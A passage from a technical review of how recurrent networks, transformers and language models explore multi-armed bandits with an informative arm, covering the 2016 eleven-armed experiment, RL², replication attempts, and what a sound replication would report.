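Training raised the average reward but also made the models more likely to abandon the best arm for good. The version trained to match UCB became greedier than UCB itself. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula in which an arm's exploration bonus depends only on how many times the model has pulled that arm. In the real UCB formula, a neglected arm's bonus grows as the game goes on, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. In the model's formula the bonus stays the same, so an arm that gives low rewards early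 may never be pulled again. Chen and colleagues attribute the greediness to an imbalance in the training data, where the few signals that favour exploring are overwhelmed by the many that favour exploiting.

This is a milder effect than the one Norman and Clune found. With 64 test bandits, 9.4% is six bandits and 4.7% is three, and the model trained on ordinary rewards abandoned the best arm as often as UCB did. Some of the greediness may be correct for the training task, because a player with 50 pulls should give up on doubtful arms sooner than a player with 300. The model also explored wastefully before training, so much of the exploration it lost was not useful. The study does show why average reward is a poor measure of exploration. A rule that always pulls the best-looking arm earned as much per pull as the model trained on the bandit's rewards, although the rule abandoned the best arm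 in a quarter of the bandits.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each arm and pull the one with the highest estimate, with no bonus for exploring. "Exploitation" in their title means that reward is the only objective, as it was in 2016. On three-armed bandits whose payoffs stayed the same for 30 pulls on average, the model scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a player who knows the best arm scores 1.

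The advantage depended on payoffs staying the same long enough to learn and on having enough memory to store what was learned. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the payoffs changed after every pull on average, and it was −0.05 when the model's memory held only 32 tokens (the units in which it reads text).

Exploration survived because of how the model was trained. Rentschler and Roberts used recorded games in which a program chose arms uniformly at random, so the training data still included an uncertain arm's rewards and what happened afterwards, however poorly the model rated that arm. In Norman and Clune's account, a network stops learning because its own choices cut off its supply of informative experience. That can't happen with random recordings, because the network's choices don't affect them. The result is therefore compatible with RL²'s failure on the safe-arm bandit, and it suggests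 another remedy, which is to separate the choices that generate the training data from the choices the network is learning to make.

When Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between pulls to 0, so that training counted only the immediate reward, their model explored the bandits about as well as before. This finding does not apply to the informative arm. They suggest that the model's value estimates vary almost at random when it has little experience, so that choosing the highest estimate resembles Thompson sampling, but they present this as a hypothesis without a theoretical basis. They also judged exploration on the bandits mainly by total reward. In a grid world, where the benefit of exploring comes later, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 when training left out discounted future rewards.

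Random variation of this kind can lead a network to try an arm that might be the best, but it gives the network no reason to pull a11, which is never the best arm.

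## Who has repeated the experiment

There is no known rerun of the eleven-armed task in the DeepMind group's later work, the best-known public code or the follow-up studies of the method. Someone may have run it in a thesis or a student project. On the available evidence, only the 2016 experiment supports the claim that a recurrent network learns to pull a11 first.

Many people have repeated the method on other bandits. A network that learns to find the better of two ordinary arms confirms that recurrent meta-reinforcement learning works, but not how reliably training produces a network that pulls an informative arm that is never the best one. Citing the 2016 result adds no evidence. The slides for a 2017 symposium talk, *Multiple Scales of Task and Reward-Based Learning* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues), list "informative choices" among the structures that the learned algorithm can exploit.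 The bandit results in those slides come from two-armed bandits and from bandits labelled with barcodes, so that entry still depends on the 2016 experiment.

### Why RL² is not a replication

Writers often treat the two 2016 papers as one. Robert Lange describes the bandit task in his public code, *'Minimal' Actor-Critic Pipeline for Memory-Based Meta-Learning*, as similar to "RL^2 by Wang et al. (2016)", but the name RL² comes from Duan and colleagues. Arthur Juliani used "RL²" in the title of an article about his own code, *Learning Policies For Learning Policies* (2017), but followed the DeepMind paper. He describes the two papers as independent work, so neither group was checking the other's result.

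Duan and colleagues trained networks on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 independent arms, in games of 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Each pull returned a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new bandits for six of the nine combinations.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
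| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

These networks gave up immediate reward to explore. After one win, an arm's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so trying a new arm next gives up 1/6 on average. A greedy player never accepts that loss, and with 50 arms and 500 pulls it earned 36.1 less than the trained network. The ten-pull games don't show whether the networks explored this way, because the greedy player did about as well in them as the other players.

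However, the new arm in these bandits might be the best one, so even a perfect score in all nine settings would not show whether the same training leads a network to pull the informative arm, a11.

In the hardest setting, the network averaged 438.9 against 463.7 for the Gittins index, or about 88% of the way from random play to Gittins. To find the cause, Duan and colleagues recorded games played by the Gittins strategy and trained the same kind of network to imitate them, using supervised learning instead of rewards. This network played new bandits as well as the Gittins strategy did. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, and the weak point was the outer-loop reinforcement learning, which had not found it.

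The outer loop struggled mainly with long games. RL² did at least as well as every other method in games of ten pulls but worse than the Gittins index in all games of 500. On randomly generated decision problems, it scored 156.2 after 10 rounds, against 150.2 for the best other method, but 1,913.7 after 100 rounds, against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that the outer loop's learning problem gets harder as games get longer. The eleven-armed task has only five pulls, which is a reason, though not a strong one, to expect a rerun to succeed. RL² failed on Norman and Clune's safe-arm bandit for a different reason, the early loss of reward, which also occurs in the eleven-armed task.

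The scores also don't show how much results vary between training runs. Duan and colleagues averaged over bandits and did not report how many networks each bandit score is based on. In their maze experiment, where they plotted several runs, performance varied greatly with the starting weights, and the published path lengths come from the best run.

Other programmers have repeated some of these bandit experiments. A PyTorch version scored 6.7 with five arms and ten pulls and 78.7 with five arms and 100 pulls. Both figures match the published ones, although they are the best scores reached during training. *ReLearn*, a reinforcement learning library, includes a training run with five arms and ten pulls as a replication of RL², using the original network size and discount factor. Both projects replicate the Berkeley experiment and use the same independent arms.

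### What others have repeated from the DeepMind paper

Most of the seven experiments in the paper by Wang and colleagues have later versions. Some of the group's members ran new versions in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018), a neuroscience paper. Outside the group, Juliani published notebooks with several of the bandits. Michaël Trazzi and Yasmine Hamdani reimplemented the two-step task in *two-step-task*. Trazzi described that work and a version of the Harlow task in an article for FloydHub, a company that rented out computing for machine learning.

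| Experiment of 2016 | DeepMind, 2018 | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent arms | yes | Juliani |
| Two linked arms | yes | Juliani |
| Eleven arms, one informative | no | none found |
| Two arms with changing payoffs | a related task, 8 training runs | Juliani |
| Two-step task | 8 training runs | Trazzi and Hamdani, 8 training runs |
| Harlow task | 50 training runs | Trazzi, simplified, 5 training runs |
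| Finding a goal in a maze | no | none found |

The 2018 paper begins with two-armed bandits, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson took the details of these from the 2016 paper. Six simulations follow, each chosen to reproduce a finding about the brain or animal behaviour. None of the six has an informative arm, and the nine supplementary figures mentioned in the main text cover other topics. The nearest case is a simulation of rats that choose between a lever with a small certain reward and a lever with a larger uncertain one, but pressing either lever gives no information about the other.

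The choice of simulations only partly explains the gap. Wang and colleagues had cited evidence in 2016 that humans and animals give up immediate reward for information, so the informative arm would have suited a neuroscience paper. The 2018 paper also shows that the group could count the networks that fell short. On the Harlow task, 14 of 50 networks (28%) reached the highest performance, close to the 26% the group had reported for a single LSTM two years earlier.

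Juliani's bandit notebook, *Meta Reinforcement Learning with A3C*, has six kinds of bandit: four with linked arms, one with independent arms and one with drifting payoffs. All six have two arms, 100 pulls and payoffs of 0 or 1. The eleven-armed task is not included, although the summary of the repository, *Meta-RL*, describes the notebook as a "set of bandit tasks described in paper". The notebook has no saved results. In his article, Juliani reports that after 20,000 training episodes the network found the better of two linked arms within a few pulls, but he doesn't give scores or the number of training runs. Other users have copied the repository more than 100 times, and one of the copies may contain an eleven-armed version.

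Anyone could adapt this notebook to the eleven-armed task, but they would have to change the entropy coefficient as well as the payoffs. Wang and colleagues lowered the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.0 during training, while the notebook fixes it at 0.05. At 0.05, the balance calculated earlier between the entropy and policy terms gives a11 about one first pull in 240 million, if later pulls are random. A network that settled into this balance before it had learned any of a11's payouts would have almost no chance of learning to start with a11. The programmer might then wrongly conclude that the 2016 result does not replicate.

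Juliani also built a bandit in which a single pull gives complete information. Two colours appear side by side in random order, and one pays 1 throughout the episode while the other pays nothing. The network learned the task in 30,000 episodes. Its performance stayed at chance for hours, then became nearly perfect within about 5,000 episodes. The first choice gives up no reward, however, because both colours look equally good at the start.

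Trazzi and Hamdani made the most careful replication attempt outside DeepMind. In their first version of the two-step task, the network received the actions and rewards of both stages, and it learned much more slowly than the published one. When they gave it only the first-stage action and the second-stage reward, the results closely matched those of the 2018 paper. They trained eight networks for 20,000 episodes instead of the original 10,000 because most needed about that long. Trazzi adds that performance stayed at zero for the first 8,000 to 12,000 episodes.

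His Harlow experiment went less well, even though he made the task easier. He replaced the pictures with identity numbers, reduced each choice to a single action and trained five networks of 48 units, each on one copy of the game. DeepMind had used 256 units and 32 copies. After about 10,000 episodes, one of the five networks still scored zero, and the best levelled off at about 40% of the maximum. Trazzi suspects the network was too small, but he does not rule out other causes. In *meta_rl*, the repository for this task, he lists longer training, more seeds and a larger network among the remaining work.

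The failed replication used five training runs, which is too few to tell whether the original result is wrong or appears only some of the time. If each run had the 28% chance of success found at DeepMind, all five would fail about one time in five.

Lange's code trains a network on a bandit whose arms give rewards with fixed probabilities. It includes a script for five random seeds, but the accompanying description contains no scores. The strongest replication of the method is the peer-reviewed comparison by Mikulik and colleagues, but all the arms in their bandits were independent. Arumugam and Griffiths included a revealing action in their test, but they tested language models, not recurrent networks trained on the task.

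### What a sound replication would report

The number of training runs matters most. A replicator would fix the settings in advance, train many networks that differ only in the random seed, and publish every result. With only a few runs, the failure rate could be substantial even if all of them succeed. Eight successes in eight runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%. This limit falls to 14% with 20 successes in 20 runs, and to 3% with 100 in 100.

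A hundred runs would be cheap. An episode has five pulls, so 20,000 episodes amount to 100,000 pulls per network. A hundred such networks would together make 10 million pulls, as many as five of the two-armed networks of 2016. (The 20,000 episodes are an assumption, taken from the first experiment of Wang and colleagues.)

For each network, the replicator would report the probability that it pulls a11 first and its average reward, since neither is enough alone. A network that starts with a11 but has learned only seven of its ten payouts, and searches blindly after the other three, averages 16.95. A network that guesses a candidate first and then uses a11 perfectly averages 17.40. The second earns more, but only the first has learned the opening move that Wang and colleagues reported. The reference score would be the Bayes-optimal 20.55. The replicator would also train a network to copy the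 optimal player, following Duan and colleagues. If that network reaches 20.55 and one trained on rewards does not, the outer loop is the cause of the shortfall.

Wang and colleagues published no results for this task with the payout given as a single number, so the reward input needs a separate test. Trazzi and Hamdani's slow first attempt shows how much such a choice can matter. A replicator would train with both the single-number and one-hot formats, using more than one schedule for the entropy coefficient, and would list every combination tried.

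Learning curves would test the earlier prediction that the probability of starting with a11 falls at first and rises once the network has learned a few of the payouts. Juliani and Trazzi saw long flat stretches, which are another reason to publish the curves, because a run stopped too early looks the same as a failure.

The last requirement is to vary the episode length and the amount of reward given up for information. Training separate sets of networks with that amount above and below the break-even values calculated earlier would show whether the outer loop finds the right opening strategy in each case.

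Fees just below the break-even value would also test Norman and Clune's explanation. Suppose a11 has a fee of 4 and the episode has five pulls. Starting with a11 is still optimal, but only for a player who uses the information well. For a network that has already learned to search the candidates, starting with a11 would bring more reward only if the network hit the target on more than about 89% of its later pulls, compared with 41% under the 2016 payoffs. If early losses suppress exploration, the share of networks that never learn to start with a11 should rise steeply as the fee approaches the break-even value of 5, even though the best strategy stays the same.

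## Transformers and language models on bandits with a revealing arm

In 2025 two groups tested transformers, instead of recurrent networks, on bandits that have an informative arm like the one in the eleven-armed task. An agent may pull such an arm because it learned to from rewards, because a prompt suggested it, or because a programmer wrote an algorithm that values information. Only the first case directly tests whether reward training can produce an agent that gives up immediate reward for information.

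### Exploration algorithms carried out through prompts

Arumugam and Griffiths wanted language-model agents that explore well in tasks described in words. They split an existing algorithm into steps and wrote a prompt for each step, rather than leaving the choice of exploration strategy to the model. They did not change the models' weights.

Their main agent carries out a form of Thompson sampling, and three prompted copies of a language model divide the work:

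- One keeps a written description of what the agent has learned and what is still uncertain, and revises it after every pull.
- Another reads that description and writes out one specific bandit that fits it, for example one in which action 7 wins.
- The last picks the action that would be best if that guess were true.

The test was Russo and Van Roy's revealing action problem, in which action 0 gives a small reward that identifies the best action. With ten ordinary actions, it has eleven arms, like the 2016 task. The prompt for the model that generates bandits includes all the payoffs, including the formula for action 0. The agent still can't choose action 0 on purpose, because action 0 is never the best action in a bandit that fits the rule.

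A more capable model would not fix this, because it would follow the prompts more faithfully and so try the ordinary actions one at a time more reliably. That takes 4.5 losing pulls on average. The language-model version therefore has the same weakness as Thompson sampling.

A second agent, which Arumugam and Griffiths call LLM-IDS, uses information-directed sampling. It keeps the written description but replaces the other two steps. For every action, one model estimates the expected regret and another estimates how many bits the action would reveal about the winner, so eleven actions require 22 estimates before each pull. An ordinary program then computes the pull probabilities that minimise the ratio of squared regret to information. In ten runs the agent followed the optimal strategy exactly, pulling action 0 first and the winner from then on.

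The estimates did not need to be very accurate. The payoffs give action 0 an expected regret of 0.85 and an information gain of 3.32 bits, compared with 0.90 and 0.47 bits for an ordinary action. The ratio of squared regret to information is about 0.22 for action 0 and 1.73 for an ordinary action. Action 0 has lower regret and reveals more, so any sensible way of combining regret and information selects it.

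LLM-IDS would probably also pull a11 in the 2016 task if its estimates were roughly right, because the same ratio favours a11 there despite its higher expected regret. Arumugam and Griffiths did not test such payoffs on a bandit.

The prompts also contain much of what the 2016 network had to learn. The prompt for estimating information includes reminders that inferior actions can be informative, that an agent can learn about the best action without choosing it, and that information is worth nothing once the agent has identified the best action. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o, the model behind these agents, could make the estimates the algorithm requires on a small problem. It is not evidence that a language model would look for a revealing arm without those instructions.

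### A price in the combination lock

Another of their tasks comes closer to a real sacrifice. The agent has eight attempts to find a code of three different digits and receives a reward of 1 for opening the lock. After each digit, it learns whether that digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or does not appear in it.

The Thompson-style agent always enters a code that could be correct, so it keeps repeating the digits it has already found. Arumugam and Griffiths describe the same behavior in the word game Wordle, where an agent that has found three of the five letters and keeps reusing them can test only two new ones per guess. LLM-IDS could leave out known digits, so it tested unknown ones faster and found the code sooner.

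If the agent knows that the code starts with 4, a guess that starts with another digit cannot open the lock. Such a guess gives up the chance of a reward on that attempt to test one more digit. The 2016 network made the same kind of trade, but here the algorithm prescribed how to weigh reward against information, and no training took place.

LLM-IDS looks only one step ahead, which is enough for the lock because feedback follows every digit. Language models of that period had trouble when the benefit came later. In one task, the agent has to swim against a river's current to reach the large reward. With three positions in the river, the Thompson-style agent failed on GPT-4o and succeeded on o1-mini, but with four positions it failed on o1-mini too. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well plan further ahead. Thompson sampling's limitation on action 0 doesn't depend on the model.

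### A transformer trained to name the best arm

Alessio Russo (not the Russo who co-wrote the 2014 paper on information-directed sampling) and colleagues did train a network, for *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*. Their bandits contain a "magic action", whose average payoff encodes which of the other arms is best. The network has to learn this encoding from experience, as the 2016 network did. The magic action also keeps the same position in every bandit, and the program draws only bandits in which it is not the best arm.

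The payoffs are noisy, unlike in the 2016 experiment, where a pull of a11 always revealed the best arm. The magic action's payoffs have a standard deviation of σ and those of the other arms have a standard deviation of 1 − σ, so the best strategy depends on σ. When σ is small, pulling the magic action reveals the best arm almost at once, while the ordinary arms are hard to tell apart. When σ is close to 1, noise obscures the code, and testing the ordinary arms directly works better.

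The training used reinforcement learning, but with an unusual reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for each pull} \\ \lambda\,\max_H P(H \mid \text{data so far}) & \text{for stopping}\end{cases}$$

Here $P(H \mid \text{data so far})$ is the probability that arm $H$ is the best, as estimated by a second transformer trained alongside the first. The training program adjusts λ until the final answer is right at least 90% of the time. The network learns to name the best arm in as few pulls as possible, and the arms' payoffs serve only as observations.

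Under this objective, a pull of the magic action counts the same as any other pull, however small its reward. This removes the need to give up reward for information, which made the 2016 task interesting. With the 2016 payoffs, a11 would be an easy choice, because one pull of it identifies the target with certainty, while a search through the candidates takes 5.4 pulls on average. The objective would also remove the early loss that Norman and Clune blame for networks that stop exploring. The study shows that reinforcement learning can teach a network to find and use a revealing arm, which is part of what Wang and colleagues claimed.

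At every noise level Russo and colleagues tried, the transformer needed close to the theoretical minimum number of pulls. It also needed consistently fewer than a version of information-directed sampling that got its probabilities from the same second network. Since both methods would get the same probabilities from the same data, the transformer's advantage came from choosing better pulls.

It is harder to tell whether the transformer weighs the quality of information. If one network handled the whole range of noise levels, it must have adjusted its pulls to the noise. If each noise level had its own network, the adjustment happened in training, as it did for Lange and Sprekeler's networks with different lifetimes.

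Another test did count payoffs. With σ at 0.1, the transformer searched until it could name an arm, then pulled that arm for the rest of the game. Its regret was lower than that of UCB, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling. Those rules were at a disadvantage, though, because they started from generic Gaussian priors that did not describe the code, whereas Wang and colleagues had given Thompson sampling the true prior. The transformer's training had also never counted the payoffs it gave up while searching, so the test measures how useful the learned search is, not whether the network would give up payoffs for information.

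Russo and colleagues also trained the system to find a hidden number between 1 and K, where each guess reveals only whether it was too high or too low. Across 100 new tasks for each K, it was always right and never needed more than log₂ K guesses. For K = 256, it averaged 6.61 guesses against a limit of 8. Nobody programmed it to halve the range each time, so the result supports the broader point that training can produce efficient search, although in this task no guess is known in advance to be wrong.

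### When the first clue reveals almost nothing

In a harder version, several magic actions form a chain. The payout of each one identifies the next, and the last identifies the best ordinary arm. The player knows only the first magic action. Russo and colleagues used ten arms, varied the number of links from one to nine, and again found that the transformer beat information-directed sampling.

A chain is difficult for any rule that looks only one pull ahead, because pulling the first link gives almost no information about which arm is best. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, uses a simplified version without noise. Suppose that two of the ten arms are links, and that a payout always shows whether an arm is the best one, a link or neither.

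Before the first pull, any of the nine other arms could be the best, an uncertainty of 3.17 bits. Pulling the first link reveals the position of the second, which rules out just one arm and removes 0.17 bits. A random pull among the nine removes 0.84 bits on average, because two times in nine it hits either the best arm or the second link, and either one identifies the best arm. A rule that always chooses the pull with the largest immediate information gain therefore skips the first link and searches at random, which takes 3.33 pulls on average to identify the best arm, while following the chain always takes two.

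With three links, following the chain becomes the slower strategy. It takes three pulls, while searching at random and using any link that turns up takes about 2.83. A good player should therefore not always follow the chain, which fits Russo and colleagues' remark that the best achievable speed depends on the mix of magic and ordinary arms.

The chain also partly supplies one of the controls missing from the 2016 experiment, an informative arm that moves. Only the first link has a known position, so the network can't store the positions of the others and has to read each one from the payout before it. Always pulling the same arms first therefore can't explain the whole strategy. The network could still have the more abstract kind of habit, and pull whichever arm the last payout points to.

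### An explicit fee for an unknown arm

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, charged language-model agents an explicit fee for exploring. Ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 played for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent either took a safe 10 or paid 8 to pull an unknown arm. That arm was worth 24 to every agent in every round, so a pull earned 16 after the fee. The prompt described the unknown arm as a gamble that might pay much more than the safe arm but might also pay less. The agents had no training on the game.

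The fee makes this task resemble the informative-arm task, but here the unknown arm is itself the better option. An agent that tries it earns 6 more in that round than it would from the safe arm, so it takes a risk but suffers no loss. There is also no correct answer to whether an agent should take the risk, because the unknown arm beats the safe one only if it is worth more than 18, and the prompt gives no probability for that.

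Ilami and Heydari studied how information spreads through a group, so they report the group's total reward, discounted by 5% per round. It averaged 1,823 when agents could not see each other's choices and 2,031 when they could see everyone's. A group that always played safe would score 1,283, and one that always chose the unknown arm would score 2,053. The averages therefore correspond to choosing the unknown arm about 70% and 97% of the time, with early rounds weighted more heavily.

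These shares combine the first gamble with all later pulls. After each round, even agents that couldn't see each other's choices received an anonymous summary that included the best reward found so far, so one agent's gamble could inform the whole group. Ilami and Heydari also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until sharing information could make a difference. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how often such models generally give up immediate reward to explore.

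The table compares these bandits with the 2016 task.

| Study | Arms | Length of a game | Cost of the revealing pull | Where the behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 11 | 5 pulls | 0.85 less than a blind pull | Training on the payoffs |
| Arumugam and Griffiths | 11 | No effect on the rule, which scores one pull at a time | None, as it pays more on average than a blind pull | Algorithm and prompts |
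| Russo and colleagues | 10 in the chain version | Until the network stops | One pull, whatever it pays | Training on fast, correct answers |
| Ilami and Heydari | 2 | 20 rounds | A fee of 8, which the arm more than repays at once | Prompt |

Only the first and third rows involve training on a reward, and only the first row's reward includes the revealing arm's low payoff. Chen and colleagues trained language models on bandit payoffs, but their bandits had no revealing arm.

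### How the names of the arms change exploration

Unlike a recurrent network, which receives an arm as a position in a list, a language model reads the arm's name. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how these names affect exploration. They prompted three models to play three-armed bandits whose arms paid 75, 50 and 25 on average. In the main comparison the payoffs had no noise, so pulling each arm once was enough to find the best.

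Only the arms' names varied. Some arms had random codes such as "f4tjo5". Others had rank labels ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), either on the matching arms or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (always pulling the best arm) to 1 (always pulling the worst). UCB, which does not use the names, scored 0.15.

| Model | Random codes | Correct rank labels | Swapped rank labels |
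|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

With random codes, Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB. With swapped labels, Qwen and OLMo pulled the worst arm most of the time, even though its payoff was visible and a single pull of another arm would have revealed a better one. Gemini mostly avoided this, except when the task was to recommend clothes and the names were real types of clothing. In that case, its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and say that firm statistical claims need more runs. The gap between 0.16 and 0.79 is large enough to take seriously, but the small differences in the table are not.

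The sign of the reward also mattered. In a separate test, the experimenters made the model pull the arm with the most attractive name first, returned a reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model switched arms on its next pull. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often when the reward was negative. Gemini did so only in the clothing task.

Both effects matter for running the eleven-armed task on a language model, though neither would matter to hand-designed bandit algorithms. An informative arm called "Lowest" might put the model off, and one called "Scout" might attract it, whatever its payout. If a11 carried a fee of 4, its payouts would run from −3.9 to −3.0, and the model might explore more because it saw a minus sign. Adding 4 to every payout would avoid this without changing the best strategy, because every episode has the same number of pulls.

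Prompt wording can have a similar influence. Exploration rose only slightly when Austin and colleagues warned the models that names might mislead, but it rose sharply when they added an instruction to explore. Arumugam and Griffiths reminded their agent in the prompt that inferior actions can be informative. This may have worked similarly, although they did not test the agent without the reminder.

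The models learn these habits from text, before any training on bandits. If a language model pulled a revealing arm after training on payoffs, that training would not necessarily be the cause. To find out, an experimenter would have to test the same model before and after the payoff training, with random codes as arm names and no advice about exploring in the prompt.
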